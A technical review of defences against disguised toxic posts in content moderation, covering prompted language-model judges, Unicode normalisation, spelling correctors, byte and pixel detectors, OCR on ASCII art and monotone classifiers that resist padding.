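Whether this works depends on what the prompt has to generalise to. A prompt that works in one wording may work less well in another, and the evidence for this is good for small and older models but weaker for large recent ones. Changes in wording had no effect above noise on GPT-5.6 Sol, but that is only one model, and it was judging agent logs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did react strongly to wording in Zhang's study, mainly on copyright.

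A prompt tuned for one model may also lose its advantage on the next, since there is little overlap between the cases that different models get wrong. This matters because companies replace their models often.

Defenders most need to know whether a prompt that handles one disguise will handle another, and the evidence on this is thin and mixed. ContiGuard's notes were useful across all nine disguises, while five examples helped only a little with disguised Korean. Hu, Zhang, and Weng and colleagues didn't use disguised toxic posts. A better experiment would put examples of one family of disguises in the prompt, test on another family, and repeat this with several prompt wordings and a current reasoning model.

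Yang and colleagues are right if they mean that nobody should rely on a prompt without testing it on the model and the disguises in question, but the evidence doesn't support ruling prompts out. If a platform already sends doubtful posts to a language model, adding a warning and an explanation of new slang to the prompt takes little effort and may help. These additions don't help with posts that the small model has already passed, or with words that the language model can't read however the prompt is worded.

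## Which rules can undo a disguise before classification?

A platform can change the text its detector receives instead of changing the detector. A program called a normaliser does this by mapping many written forms of a text to one standard form. If it rewrites "id10t" as "idiot", the platform doesn't need new training data or a better prompt. For some disguises, engineers can prove that the normaliser works.

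### What a normaliser guarantees

Let *f* be a classifier, *x* a text and *S* a set of changes, such as writing 0 for o. The classifier is invariant under *S* if

*f*(*T*(*x*)) = *f*(*x*) for every text *x* and every change *T* in *S*.

Now let *c* be a normaliser that undoes these changes, so that *c*(*T*(*x*)) = *c*(*x*) for every *x* and every *T* in *S*. If the platform runs *c* first, its system computes *f*(*c*(*x*)), and for a disguised text

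*f*(*c*(*T*(*x*))) = *f*(*c*(*x*)),

because *f* receives the same string both times. The proof uses only one fact about *f*, that it gives the same answer to the same string. It therefore holds for any BERT-family detector and for a closed service that the platform rents. It doesn't quite hold for a prompted language model, since some of those change their verdicts between identical runs.

Combining changes doesn't help the user either, because *c*(*T*₂(*T*₁(*x*))) = *c*(*T*₁(*x*)) = *c*(*x*). In contrast, the detectors that Kang and colleagues fine-tuned on one disguise lost about nine points of accuracy on comments that combined it with another.

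Fine-tuning gives no such guarantee, because it only pushes *f*(*T*(*x*)) towards *f*(*x*) on the training samples.

Invariance doesn't guarantee accuracy. A detector that misses "idiot" will also miss "id10t" after normalisation. A normaliser that rewrote every post as the letter "a" would satisfy the equation but be useless. A good rule has to merge the disguised word with the ordinary one without merging words that mean different things, and most rules have trouble doing both.

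### Unicode's rules

The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) defines a procedure called NFKC. It breaks each character into its basic parts, replaces stylistic variants with the ordinary character, and then rejoins letters and accents. This undoes the "bold" and "cursive" letters that people paste into profiles, as well as circled, superscript and extra-wide characters. It doesn't change plain English letters and digits, so "id10t" stays the same. A Cyrillic "о" also stays the same, because it is a separate letter, not a variant of the Latin one.

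The Unicode Consortium warns against applying NFKC blindly, since it can remove distinctions that matter. For example, it turns 2⁵ into 25. This is a smaller problem in moderation, because the platform can normalise a copy for the detector and publish the original. Joining two normalised strings doesn't always produce a normalised string, so a platform that scores several chat messages together should join them before normalising.

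NFKC also leaves many invisible characters in place, so the next step deletes them. Deleting them is nearly harmless in English, but some languages need them. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (Technical Standard 39, 2026) gives the example of a Persian word that means "a letter" with an invisible character in the middle and "names of" without it. The usual spelling of "Sri Lanka" in Sinhala needs one too. The standard describes the positions where these characters are legitimate, mostly between letters that would otherwise join. Latin letters don't join like this, so a normaliser can delete the characters from English words and keep them in Persian ones.

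For look-alike letters, Technical Standard 39 has a table that assigns characters that look alike to the same prototype. The table has about 6,565 entries, according to paultendo's *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*. A program splits accented characters into letter and accent, deletes invisible characters, replaces each remaining character with its prototype, and splits accented characters again. The result is the text's skeleton. "Paypal" has the same skeleton whether its a's are Latin or Cyrillic, and the skeleton meets the condition *c*(*T*(*x*)) = *c*(*x*) for any swap between characters with the same prototype.

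But skeletons are meant for comparing strings, not for reading. The Unicode Consortium likens them to hash codes and notes that they can change between versions of Unicode. In its worked example, the digit 1 becomes a lowercase L. The skeleton of "id10t" therefore has an l where a person would read an i, and "1 person" becomes "l person". A 1 looks like an l in many fonts, but reading it as an i is a leetspeak convention.

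BERT learned from ordinary English, so feeding it skeletons would probably reduce its accuracy. Engineers can instead compare each word's skeleton with those of known insults, or use only the entries that turn foreign letters into Latin ones and leave the digits for a separate rule.

The order of the steps affects the result. According to the title of paultendo's post, NFKC and the look-alike table disagree on 31 characters, and for those the result can depend on which runs first. For instance, NFKC turns the old-fashioned long s (ſ) into an s, although it looks more like an f. Lowercasing should come after both steps. Some styled capitals have no lowercase form until NFKC has turned them into ordinary letters, and a Cyrillic В looks like a Latin B only as a capital (its lowercase form is в).

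Lowercasing turns "IdIoT" into "idiot" and loses little apart from the use of capitals for shouting and the difference between "US" and "us". Uncased BERT models already lowercase text, but they also strip accents, which is riskier. In Spanish, removing accents turns "año" (year) into "ano" (anus).

### Posts in Russian and Greek

The look-alike table turns the Russian word "сор", meaning litter, into "cop" because its three Cyrillic letters look like Latin ones. Greek has the same problem with letters such as capital alpha, which looks like a Latin A. The Unicode Consortium warns that a simple check for words with a look-alike in another alphabet would flag many legitimate Latin and Cyrillic words.

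A safer rule replaces letters only in words that mix alphabets. Unicode lists the scripts that use each character, and the normaliser checks whether all the characters in a word have a script in common. It repairs "Paypal" with Cyrillic a's, which fails this check, but leaves "Сор" unchanged because all its letters are Cyrillic. The check ignores digits and punctuation. Japanese normally combines three scripts, but Unicode treats that combination as one writing system.

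The table replaces the Cyrillic с with the Latin c, which is the wrong direction for restoring a Russian insult that contains one Latin letter. A platform with Russian users also needs a table that maps Latin letters to Cyrillic ones.

This rule misses words written entirely in look-alikes. The Unicode Consortium gives the example of "ѕсоре", which reads as "scope" but is all Cyrillic. Such a word is suspicious in an otherwise English post, but replacing its letters would garble real Russian words that bilingual people use in English sentences. The platform could score the post both with and without the replacement and send it to a moderator if the two scores differ a lot. I expect few posts to need this on an English-language site and many more on one with Russian or Greek users.

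### Repeated letters and digits

Unicode has no rules for "iiiddioot" or "id10t", because each character in them is an ordinary one. Engineers have to write these rules themselves.

The simplest rule for repeated letters cuts every run down to one letter. It turns "iiiddioot" into "idiot", but it also turns "good" into "god". Checking candidates against a dictionary helps. For "iiiddioot", the program tries one and two letters for each of the three runs, which gives 2³ = 8 candidates, and only "idiot" is a word. A dictionary isn't enough to resolve "loooser", which could be "loser" or "looser". The rule also has to skip digits, or $1000 becomes $10.

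A rule that replaces 1 with i and 0 with o restores "id10t" to "idiot", but it also turns "10 people" into "io people". The table shows the effect of adding two restrictions to this rule.

| Original | Replace every digit | Only in words that contain letters | Only if the result is also a known word |
|---|---|---|---|
| id10t | idiot | idiot | idiot |
| 10 people | io people | 10 people | 10 people |
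| 10th place | ioth place | ioth place | 10th place |
| room b10 | room bio | room bio | room bio |

Each restriction protects some harmless text but also removes some disguises from *S*. For example, if the rule skips strings made only of digits, the guarantee no longer covers a word written entirely in digits.

A digit can also stand for more than one letter. If 1 can be i, l or itself, and 0 can be o or itself, "id10t" has 3 × 2 = 6 readings, of which only "idiot" is a word. But "a1l" could be "all" or "ail", and because both are words, a dictionary lookup can't settle which was meant. Rules also interact. Replacing the digits in "idi00t" gives "idioot", so the rule for repeated letters has to run again after the rule for digits.

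A missing letter is harder still to undo, because "idot" contains no wrong character to replace. The normaliser has to guess the word, and a good guess depends on the rest of the sentence.

### Correctors that learn

Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, put a small neural network in front of the classifier to guess each intended word. The network receives the word's first letter, its last letter and a count of each letter in between, regardless of order. It also uses the neighbouring words to make its guess.

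They tested it on film reviews, which BERT had to classify as positive or negative. A program kept changing letters inside words until BERT's classification changed. The table gives BERT's accuracy in percent.

| Defence | No changes | One changed letter | Two changed letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3 | 45.8 | 24.6 |
| Adversarial training | 89.6 | 47.0 | 20.2 |
| Ordinary spell checker | 89.0 | 67.0 | 55.0 |
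| Network, unknown words left alone | 89.8 | 68.0 | 58.5 |
| Network, second network for unknown words | 89.3 | 73.0 | 67.5 |
| Network, unknown words become "a" | 88.3 | 75.0 | 68.0 |

When the program could only swap neighbouring letters, the last version scored 88.3%, the same as on unchanged reviews, as the proof implies. Swapping letters inside a word doesn't change the count, so the network receives the same input and BERT receives the same text. Adding letters does change the count, and accuracy fell to 78.0% with one added letter.

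Adversarial training barely helped on film reviews, but Bespalov and colleagues found that similar training helped toxicity detectors much more. The film-review result may therefore not apply to toxic comments.

The version that writes "a" protected BERT better than the version with a second network, even though the latter recovered the most words, with 6.9% wrong compared with 10.6%. Pruthi and colleagues explain this with a measure they call sensitivity, the number of different outputs that a set of altered sentences produces, divided by the number of sentences. Sensitivity was 11.3% for the version that writes "a", 14.7% with the second network and 30.3% when the network left unknown words alone. With fewer different outputs, the attacking program has fewer chances to find one that BERT gets wrong.

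Replacing unknown words with "a" is dangerous in a toxicity filter, however, because it erases any disguised insult the network doesn't recognise. The remaining words in a film review usually still show its tone, but nothing in "You are a a" shows that it was an insult. The network also changed correctly spelled names, which lowered accuracy on unaltered text from 89% to 84% in a second task, judging whether two sentences mean the same.

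The normaliser in *Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) groups words that share a possible typo and replaces every word with the most common member of its group. For example, "aut" could be a typo for "at" or "aunt". If those two words are in the same group, "aut" gets the same replacement whichever one the writer meant, so the normaliser doesn't have to recover the intended word.

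Large groups make the output more stable but destroy more meaning. Jones and colleagues choose the groups by looking for a high value of

Φ = γ · Fid + (1 − γ) · Stab,

where γ sets the balance. Stability is

Stab = −Σ ρ(*w*) · |*B*(*w*)|,

where ρ(*w*) is how common the word *w* is and |*B*(*w*)| is how many different outputs its typos can lead to. Fidelity, Fid, falls when common words share a group. For two words that account for shares *p* and 1 − *p* of a group's use, the penalty is proportional to 2*p*(1 − *p*). That gives 0.5 if the words are equally common but only 0.18 if one is nine times as common as the other, so the method prefers to merge rare words into common ones.

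They averaged results over six language tasks, none of them about toxicity. Under a simple search for harmful typos, BERT's accuracy fell from 86.2% to 6.6%, and BERT with Pruthi and colleagues' corrector reached 35.3%. BERT with grouped words reached 71.3%, and this figure covers every allowed combination of typos. "The movie was miserable" alone has 431,842,320 such combinations, but grouping maps them to so few outputs that a program can check them all. Depending on the task, only 25% to 66% of the texts had a single output for all their typo combinations.

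Accuracy on ordinary text fell by ten points, to 76.1%. The groups could do more harm in toxicity classification than that drop suggests. "Maron" is one letter away from both "moron" and "maroon", so a normaliser that prioritises stability would put the insult and the colour in the same group.

### Restoring toxic text in Chinese and Korean

More recent work focuses on restoring toxic text, and much of it deals with languages where users can respell a word by its sound. In *Lost in Pronunciation*, Guo, He and colleagues (2025) collected 500 offensive posts disguised this way from the Chinese social network RedNote, so people do use this disguise in practice.

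In Chinese, users write "spicy chicken" (*là jī*) for "rubbish" (*lā jī*). *Breaking the Cloak!* (Ma, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that undoes this in two steps. It first marks every stretch of a post that sounds the same as a word on a list of toxic words, allowing for regional accents. This finds most disguised words but also many harmless ones. For example, "clean" (*gān jìng*) sounds close enough to "troll" (*gàng jīng*) to match, which is the same problem as with "10 people".

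A language model then filters the matches. If *X* is the sentence as written and *X*′ is the sentence with the toxic word put in, the program makes the replacement only when

log *P*(*X*′) − log *P*(*X*) > 0,

that is, when the model finds the toxic version more probable. It starts with the largest difference and recalculates after each replacement, because restoring one word can make the next more plausible. The model needs no prompt and no extra training. A cheaper version uses BERT.

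| Method | Disguised characters restored | Replacements that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Matching by sound only | 77.8% | 9.7% |
| With BERT filter | 54.5% | 83.0% |
| With language-model filter | 64.1% | 90.4% |

The filter makes the rule usable but removes the guarantee that *c*(*T*(*x*)) = *c*(*x*). Whether the program restores a word now depends on a model's estimate of the sentence, so the equality holds for some posts and fails for others. The accuracy of the rule without the filter also varies a great deal between datasets. On a second dataset, matching alone was correct 85.8% of the time.

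Rules are easier to extend than a fine-tuned detector. When Ma and colleagues replaced their table of similar sounds with a table of similar shapes and changed nothing else, the version with the language model got 94.9% of the sentences right. But the program can restore only words on its list, and it doesn't handle new slang or emoji that stand in for words.

In Korean, automatic restoration can fall well short of human reading. Lee and colleagues asked three native speakers to restore 500 disguised sentences and scored the results from 0 to 100 by how closely the characters matched the original. The speakers averaged 82.1. GPT-4.1, now an older model, scored 52.6 with five examples in its prompt, and a small Qwen2.5 model fine-tuned for the task scored 36.3. On 144 disguised reviews from real websites, the fine-tuned model scored 22.0. A detector may not need the whole sentence, though,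 because it can still flag a post if the normaliser restores the insult but garbles the rest.

Rules may also help where training helps least. After Lee and colleagues fine-tuned one detector on disguised Korean, it still misclassified 36% of the sentences with inserted symbols or emoji, compared with 27% of those respelled by sound. The sentences combined several disguises, so the comparison is rough. Deleting stray symbols is one of the easiest rules to write, and a platform worried about losing the tone that emoji carry can score the post with and without them.

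### Markup and emphasis

The normaliser should handle formatting tags first, because a tag in the middle of a word stops the spelling rules from matching that word. It should delete a bold or colour tag without leaving a space, so that a word with one bold letter stays in one piece. It should replace a paragraph tag with a line break, so that two words don't run together.

Deleting the tags also deletes the emphasis, which readers use. NFKC can have the same effect on "bold" Unicode letters. It helps when a user writes a whole insult in them, because it restores the ordinary letters, but if only a few letters of a harmless sentence are bold and those letters spell an insult, NFKC removes the one clue the detector could have used. The Unicode Consortium points out that formatting can preserve such distinctions, but that doesn't help if the platform strips the formatting too. A detector shouldn't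 be invariant under a change that gives readers a different message.

One possible remedy is to classify the emphasised text as a second input. Let *e*(*x*) be the emphasised characters of a post in their original order, collected before NFKC and the removal of tags. The platform would then use the higher of two scores:

score = max(*f*(*c*(*x*)), *f*(*c*(*e*(*x*))))

If the emphasised letters in "I did it on time" are I, d, i, o and t, the detector receives both the harmless sentence and "idiot". A post with several colours would need one extra string per colour. The method could also help against dilution when a user highlights the toxic words and leaves the padding plain.

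This proposed design is untested, and it could flag harmless sentences. In "Never call anyone an **idiot**", the second input is just "idiot", without the context that makes the sentence harmless. The platform could restrict the second input to emphasis that covers only part of a word, which is rarer in ordinary writing, and send highlighted whole words to a moderator instead of removing the post automatically.

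## Does a detector that reads characters or images resist better?

A normaliser restores a disguised word before the tokenizer can split it into unfamiliar pieces. Changing the detector's input also avoids those pieces. Character and byte models use no word-piece vocabulary, and pixel models process an image of the text. Either change can make some disguises nearly harmless without anyone listing them in advance.

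### One word as characters, bytes and pixels

Google's CANINE (2021) processes text one code point at a time. Google's ByT5 (2021) processes bytes, the units in which computers store text. Its vocabulary has only 259 entries, for the 256 possible bytes and three special markers. An English letter or a digit takes one byte, whose value equals its code point. A Cyrillic letter takes two bytes, and a Chinese character usually takes three.

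Pixel models first render the text as an image. PIXEL, the model in *Language Modelling with Pixels* (2022), splits the image into small squares called patches and turns the pixels of each patch into a vector. In 2021, Salesky and colleagues had already used overlapping slices of such an image to translate text.

| Input | "idiot" | "id10t" | "idiot" with a Cyrillic о |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT's pieces | idiot | id, ##10, ##t | other pieces, or the "unknown" marker |
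| Code points | 105, 100, 105, 111, 116 | 105, 100, 49, 48, 116 | 105, 100, 105, 1086, 116 |
| Bytes | 105, 100, 105, 111, 116 | 105, 100, 49, 48, 116 | 105, 100, 105, 208, 190, 116 |
| Pixels | a picture of the word | a similar picture | the same picture, if the font draws both letters alike |

When a detector reads code points or bytes, changing one letter doesn't change how the neighbouring letters are encoded. The digit 1 is also the same unit in every word, so if the network learns from "id10t" that a 1 can stand for an i, it may apply this to other words. BERT's word pieces obscure that similarity between words. Repeated letters are also easier to handle, because "iiiddioot" becomes nine familiar bytes.

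Byte models also keep the spaces and line breaks that BERT's tokenizer discards, so they have a chance of catching layout disguises. But if a word runs down a block of 40-character lines, its letters are 41 positions apart, counting the line break, and the network has to learn to connect them. Byte input doesn't help against dilution, and padding fills a byte model's maximum length sooner.

### A toxicity detector built on bytes

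Researchers used character-based models to detect abuse before BERT existed. Many detectors at the time assigned the same vector to every word absent from their training data, so they couldn't distinguish a disguised insult from a rare name. *Neural Character-based Composition Models for Abuse Detection* (2018) describes a network that predicts a vector for an unknown word from its characters, which improved detection on three datasets of Twitter and Wikipedia comments.

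The most direct evidence on bytes comes from Perspective itself. Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022), in *A New Generation of Perspective API*, describe a byte-level toxicity detector called UTC. Long byte sequences are slow to process, so UTC learns to group them. For each position in the text, it builds candidate blocks of one to four bytes. If "id10t" were the whole input, the candidates at the 1 would be "1", "10", "id1" and "id10". UTC scores each block, converts the scores into weights *P* that add up to 1, and computes

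*x̂* = *P*₁*x*₁ + *P*₂*x*₂ + *P*₃*x*₃ + *P*₄*x*₄

where *x*₂, for example, is the vector for the two-byte block. It then averages neighbouring positions in pairs, which halves the length. This does a tokenizer's job, but training adjusts the weights along with the rest of the network, so the grouping can adapt to odd spellings.

To test robustness, Lees and colleagues disguised a public set of English news comments. A program replaced each letter with a readable substitute at a set probability, which ranged from 0 to 50% in ten-point steps, and sometimes removed vowels. None of the detectors had trained on these disguises. They performed about equally well on ordinary text, and all got worse as the program altered more letters. But UTC beat the older Perspective, a BERT detector pretrained on comments and a small version of mT5 (a multilingual subword model) at every level of disguise.

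The researchers then fine-tuned two of the detectors on comments with 30% of the letters altered. UTC's AUC recovered fully, to 86.0%. The small mT5 reached 84.5%, 2.1 points below its score on ordinary text. The gap between the two is modest, and reading bytes may not explain all of it, because UTC was also pretrained on billions of user comments that mT5 never received. The test also used the same kind of disguise as the training, so it doesn't show whether a byte model trained on substituted letters copes better than BERT with, say, swapped ones.

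The advantage is small or absent when spelling isn't the problem. On ordinary English comments from Perspective's traffic, UTC's AUC was 97.7%, slightly below the BERT detector's 98.2%. On subtle insults without disguised spelling, UTC matched a larger mT5.

UTC was fast enough to run as a public service. In load tests, the smaller version answered 1,000 requests a second on a single Google AI chip, with a median delay of 45 milliseconds. The larger version, which Jigsaw launched for ten new languages in December 2021, took about 200 milliseconds at around 15 requests a second. Lees and colleagues expected this delay to fall with more traffic, because the server waited to collect requests into batches. Grouping the bytes and removing an unneeded half of the network made fine-tuning 80% faster than with a plain byte model.

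English stayed on the older model at launch, although Jigsaw planned to move it later. It is unclear whether that move had happened by the time Perspective was tested on DynEscape, so Perspective's poor results there may not be evidence about byte models.

### Fourteen tokenizers, one model

Detectors usually differ in several ways, so comparing two of them can't isolate the effect of the input. In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) trained fourteen language models with the same design, starting weights and source of text, but different tokenizers. They wrote 40 easy questions, such as how many days are in a week, and had native speakers alter them in ways that real users might. Answering these questions tests whether a model can still make sense of altered text, not whether it recognises an insult.

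The table shows each model's accuracy on the ordinary English questions, then the share of that accuracy it lost on three kinds of altered English text. mBERT is the multilingual version of BERT.

| Tokenizer | Ordinary text | Loss, spelling errors | Loss, look-alike letters | Loss, styled Unicode letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByT5 (bytes) | 90% | 6% | 6% | 53% |
| mBERT (word pieces) | 93% | 15% | 8% | 61% |
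| XGLM (word pieces after NFKC) | 95% | 13% | 3% | 11% |
| Average of all fourteen | 95% | 14% | 11% | 53% |

Reading bytes helped most with misspellings. With so few questions, the differences between the three models shown on look-alike letters are too small to mean much. On styled letters, ByT5 did no better than average, because a "bold" Unicode letter shares no bytes with the plain one. XGLM did far better because of a single preprocessing rule, NFKC, which turns styled letters into ordinary ones. A platform that uses a byte model should therefore still normalise text before the model reads it.

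Larger models weren't much more robust. When Altıntaş and colleagues trained models of three sizes with the same tokenizer, the average loss was 26% with 300 million parameters, 26% with one billion and 22% with seven billion.

ByT5 also needs more computation for the same text. Each model trained on 100 billion tokens, which covered about 446 gigabytes of text for mBERT but only 100 for ByT5, so ByT5 has about four and a half times as many units to process for the same amount of text. "You are an id10t" is sixteen bytes but only six BERT pieces. Each layer compares every unit with every other, so a byte model makes 256 comparisons per layer instead of 36. ByT5 may have scored lower on ordinary questions partly because it trained on less text.

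The Byte Latent Transformer (2024) reduces this computation by grouping bytes into patches of varying length, with longer patches where the next byte is easy to predict. According to *Beyond Perplexity* (2026), it performs about as well as Meta's Llama 3 and takes half the computation to run. If that holds for moderation, speed is no longer a strong reason to prefer word pieces, but the comparison doesn't cover disguised toxicity.

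Training may matter as much as the form of input. In *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) confirmed that changing one character disturbs a tokenizer's output more than dropping a whole word. But they also found that eight text encoders with very different reactions to noise behaved almost alike after brief further training. An engineer with a working BERT detector might therefore get much of the benefit of switching to characters or images by training the existing detector on noisy text.

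### Look-alike letters in a picture

Pixel models can be completely unaffected by some disguises that change only the character codes. If a Cyrillic о and a Latin o produce the same pixels, the classifier receives the same input for both and must give the same answer. A normaliser provides the same guarantee, but it relies on a table of look-alikes instead of the font. The pixel model's guarantee also covers invisible characters if the drawing program gives them no width. It fails if the font draws the two letters slightly differently, or if one of them is missing and has to come from another font.

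A detector that reads images isn't guaranteed to treat "id10t" like "idiot." A 1 resembles an i and a 0 resembles an o, but the pixels differ, so the network has to learn that these shapes can stand for one another. Adding or dropping a letter also shifts the text after it sideways, so the image patches divide that text in different places.

The measurements match this reasoning. When look-alike characters replaced some letters, PIXEL still labelled parts of speech with over 92% accuracy, while BERT's accuracy fell to 38%. Most other small spelling changes hardly affected either model, so PIXEL had no great advantage there. Labelling parts of speech is also much easier than judging toxicity.

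Later work extends pixel input to models that generate text. In *Enhancing Robustness of Autoregressive Language Models against Orthographic Attacks via Pixel-based Approach* (2025), a pixel model's accuracy on altered film reviews fell by 0.3, compared with 0.6 for a text model. If those are fractions of 1, the text model scored below chance on a two-answer task, which suggests that many of its replies were unusable. The pixel model was more robust, but its loss was still large.

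### Moderating the post as displayed

A platform can work from images without a special pixel model. It can render the whole post as users would see it and give the picture to a vision-language model, a language model that also accepts images. It can also use optical character recognition (OCR) to turn the picture back into text for an ordinary detector.

Rendering the whole post as an image can recover information that earlier steps discarded. The image preserves the vertical arrangement of lines, and it shows colours if the renderer receives the formatting. Text that readers can't see, such as white words on a white background, is invisible in the image too. This prevents one form of dilution, in which the sender adds harmless text that is hidden from readers but not from the filter.

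Spam filters already use this approach. *VBSF* (Hossary and Tomasin, 2025) renders each incoming email as it would appear on a user's screen. OCR then extracts the visible words for two text classifiers, an image classifier examines the rendered email, and a final classifier combines their results. Hossary and Tomasin report accuracy above 98%. Spam is often easier to recognise than an insult, though, because it has to tell people what to buy or click.

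The best direct comparison for toxicity is in Chinese. *SinoGlyphBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave language models the same disguised posts as text and as pictures. One disguise splits a character into its parts, so that 加 ("add") becomes 力口. The other replaces those parts with similar-looking symbols from another script, so that 加 becomes the Japanese カロ. Both remain easy to read. Two annotators who saw only the altered characters identified the original 99% of the time.

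The table shows how often each model still classified a post correctly after it was disguised, counting only posts the model had classified correctly when undisguised. The figures are averages across versions that disguise the important words, the rest of the post, or both.

| Input and prompt | Split characters | Symbols from another script |
|---|---|---|
| Text, ordinary prompt | 83.6% | 76.2% |
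| Text, prompt with a warning | 84.6% | 77.6% |
| Picture, ordinary prompt | 78.1% | 80.7% |
| Picture, prompt with a warning | 79.6% | 81.7% |

Giving models pictures instead of text helped with the foreign symbols, which look right but have the wrong code points. It hurt with split characters, perhaps because the parts are still ordinary Chinese characters that a text model can recombine. With the ordinary prompt, the average over the two disguises was 79.9% for text and 79.4% for pictures, so switching to pictures gained nothing overall. Differences of a point or two are unreliable because twelve models received the text and only ten received the pictures.

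The warnings about disguises added only 1.0 to 1.5 points. The studies of prompt wording lacked this kind of prompt-based test, and its result supports Yang and colleagues' low expectations, at least for general warnings.

Reading the text more accurately would still leave many errors in place. Wang and colleagues had each model write down the visible text, then the intended message, and then its verdict. Depending on how strictly they compared the texts, the first error was in reading for 17% to 34% of the answers, in recovering the message for 10% to 15%, and in the verdict for 27% to 39%. Many of the wrong verdicts have nothing to do with disguise, since the models agreed with the reference labels on only about 65% of the ordinary posts.

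### When a smaller picture works better

A detector that reads images should help most with ASCII art, because people recognise the word only by its overall shape. Hua and West (2026), in *Resolution Thresholds in VLM Detection of Harmful ASCII Art*, found that image size strongly affects whether vision-language models recognise the word.

They drew 20 harmful English words or phrases and 20 Chinese ones in large letters made of small characters. They used eight kinds of small character, including solid blocks, digits, emoji and whole words, and saved every drawing at ten sizes, from full size down to a tenth of the width and height. They gave the resulting 3,200 pictures to eight models, including Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2.5, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 4 Maverick.

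Each model had to classify the picture's main emotion as positive, negative or neutral, and Hua and West counted "negative" as a detection. They reasoned that the small characters were harmless, so only a model that recognised the large word would label the picture negative.

Detection generally fell as the pictures got larger. Of the 62 combinations of model and small character that could be tested, 37 showed a statistically significant fall and none showed a significant rise. The likely reason is that in a large, sharp picture the model reads the small characters and misses the shape they form. Shrinking the picture blurs the characters together. The results for solid blocks fit this explanation, because blocks contain nothing to read and their size made a significant difference for only one model.

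To find where detection fails, the researchers fitted a curve to each combination:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(α + β*s*))

Here *p* is the probability of detection and *s* is the picture's scale, from 0.1 to 1. Detection is 50% at *s* = −α/β. With invented values of α = 2 and β = −5, that scale is 0.4, and the model would detect 73% of the words at a scale of 0.2 but only 5% at full size.

No single picture size suited every model. For Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-VL, the estimated threshold was above zero for all eight kinds of drawing, so shrinking the picture could help. Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Small and Nemotron Nano mostly stayed below 50% even on the smallest pictures. Size hardly affected Grok 4.1 Fast. English and Chinese words gave similar results. Only 30 of 640 comparisons differed significantly, although 20 words per language is too few to reveal small differences.

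The distraction is clearest in drawings made of small Chinese words. Kimi and Qwen, both built in China, together detected 69% of these drawings at the smallest scale and none at the three largest. The other six models' detection rate fell from 36% to between 11% and 13%. Perhaps models that read Chinese well are more easily distracted by it, but Hua and West stress that two models are too few to establish this.

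Hua and West advise platforms to shrink pictures below the size threshold of the model the platform uses. They didn't test this as a defence, and their measure makes the benefit hard to judge. They included no drawings of harmless words, so a model that tends to call dark, blurry pictures "negative" would seem to improve as the pictures shrink. The measure can also count a correct reading as a miss. In one published example, Gemini transcribed a misspelled swear word correctly but called the picture neutral because it was plain text. A better test would include harmless ASCII art and ask the model whether each picture contains an insult.

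Shrinking every picture would also make ordinary small text unreadable. Berezin and colleagues point out that a filter has to check both the large letters and the characters inside them, or users could hide toxic text inside a harmless drawing. A platform would therefore have to classify each picture at several sizes and act on the highest toxicity score, which would probably raise the false-positive rate.

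### Character recognition as a repair step

OCR lets the platform keep its existing detector. It suits encoding disguises, since a program that recognises shapes should return the same letter for a Latin o and a Cyrillic one.

OCR is much less dependable on ASCII art. For ToxASCII, Berezin and colleagues tried two widely used OCR programs, Tesseract and EasyOCR, on large letters filled with other text. They first shrank or blurred the pictures so that only the large letters remained legible. The programs sometimes recovered the phrase, but not consistently across fonts and phrases, and the team reports no success rates. They concluded that OCR would need fine-tuning for this purpose.

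OCR is also vulnerable to accents. *When Vision Fails* (2023) notes that earlier researchers had proposed OCR as a "catch-all defense" against invisible changes to a text, but that added accent marks can be almost as hard to notice and still substantially lower OCR's accuracy. A normaliser can remove accents before the platform renders the post as an image, at least in languages that don't need them.

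### Fonts, screens and cost

A detector that reads images has an easier task when the platform chooses the font than when the user does. *An Image is Worth a Thousand Toxic Words* (2023), which describes tests for moderation software, lists a change of font among the things that make toxic text in pictures harder to recognise. A user who uploads a finished picture has already chosen the font. When the platform turns a text post into an image itself, it can use large black letters in a plain font on a white background, as Wang and colleagues did. Their results are therefore closer to a best case than to what a platform would get on uploaded screenshots.

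The image a platform gives its detector may not match what readers see. ASCII art 60 characters wide may be clear on a desktop but unreadable on a phone that wraps lines after 35. Some ASCII art also needs a font in which every character has the same width. The platform should render posts the way its own app displays them, and if the app and the website differ, it may need an image of each version.

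Pictures also take more processing than text. At the size Wang and colleagues used, a full line of 32 Chinese characters is 2,048 pixels wide and 64 high. A model that cut this picture into patches of 16 by 16 pixels would process 512 patches, while a byte model would process 96 bytes for the same line. The ratio varies because vision-language models divide pictures in different ways.

Classifying smaller copies of a picture as well adds little computation, because halving the width and height leaves a quarter of the pixels. Using the full picture plus copies at a half and a fifth of its width and height means processing 1 + 0.25 + 0.04 = 1.29 times as many pixels as the full picture alone, though it still takes three requests if the model handles one picture at a time. Converting fewer posts to pictures saves more than dropping the smaller copies. A simple program can pick out posts with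 coloured text, many short lines or long runs of punctuation, and leave ordinary sentences to the text detector.

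## What can the design of a classifier guarantee?

A detector that reads bytes or pictures is less sensitive to some disguises, but engineers usually have to run tests to find out how much less. For a few designs, they can prove in advance that harmless padding can't lower a post's score, however much a user adds, or that no combination of a few edits can change the verdict on a particular post. Yang and colleagues recommend building such properties into the classifier, though each makes it less accurate.

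### A score that padding can't lower

A classifier *F* is monotone under added text if

*F*(*x*′) ≥ *F*(*x*) whenever *x*′ is *x* with text added.

This requirement is weaker than the invariance that a normaliser provides, because the score may still rise. But it is enough to defend against dilution, because if the bare insult scores above the platform's threshold, so does every padded version of it.

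The simplest monotone classifier adds the weights of the words in a post to a constant *b*, then uses the logistic function to convert the total to a score between 0 and 1. Suppose "idiot" has a weight of 2.5, "you" has 0.3 and *b* is −2. "You are an idiot" totals 0.8, which gives a score of 0.69. An ordinary classifier also learns negative weights for words that are common in friendly posts, say −1.5 for "thanks" and −1.2 for "great". Adding those two words lowers the total to −1.9 and the score to 0.13. A monotone classifier can't have negative weights, so its score stays at 0.69.

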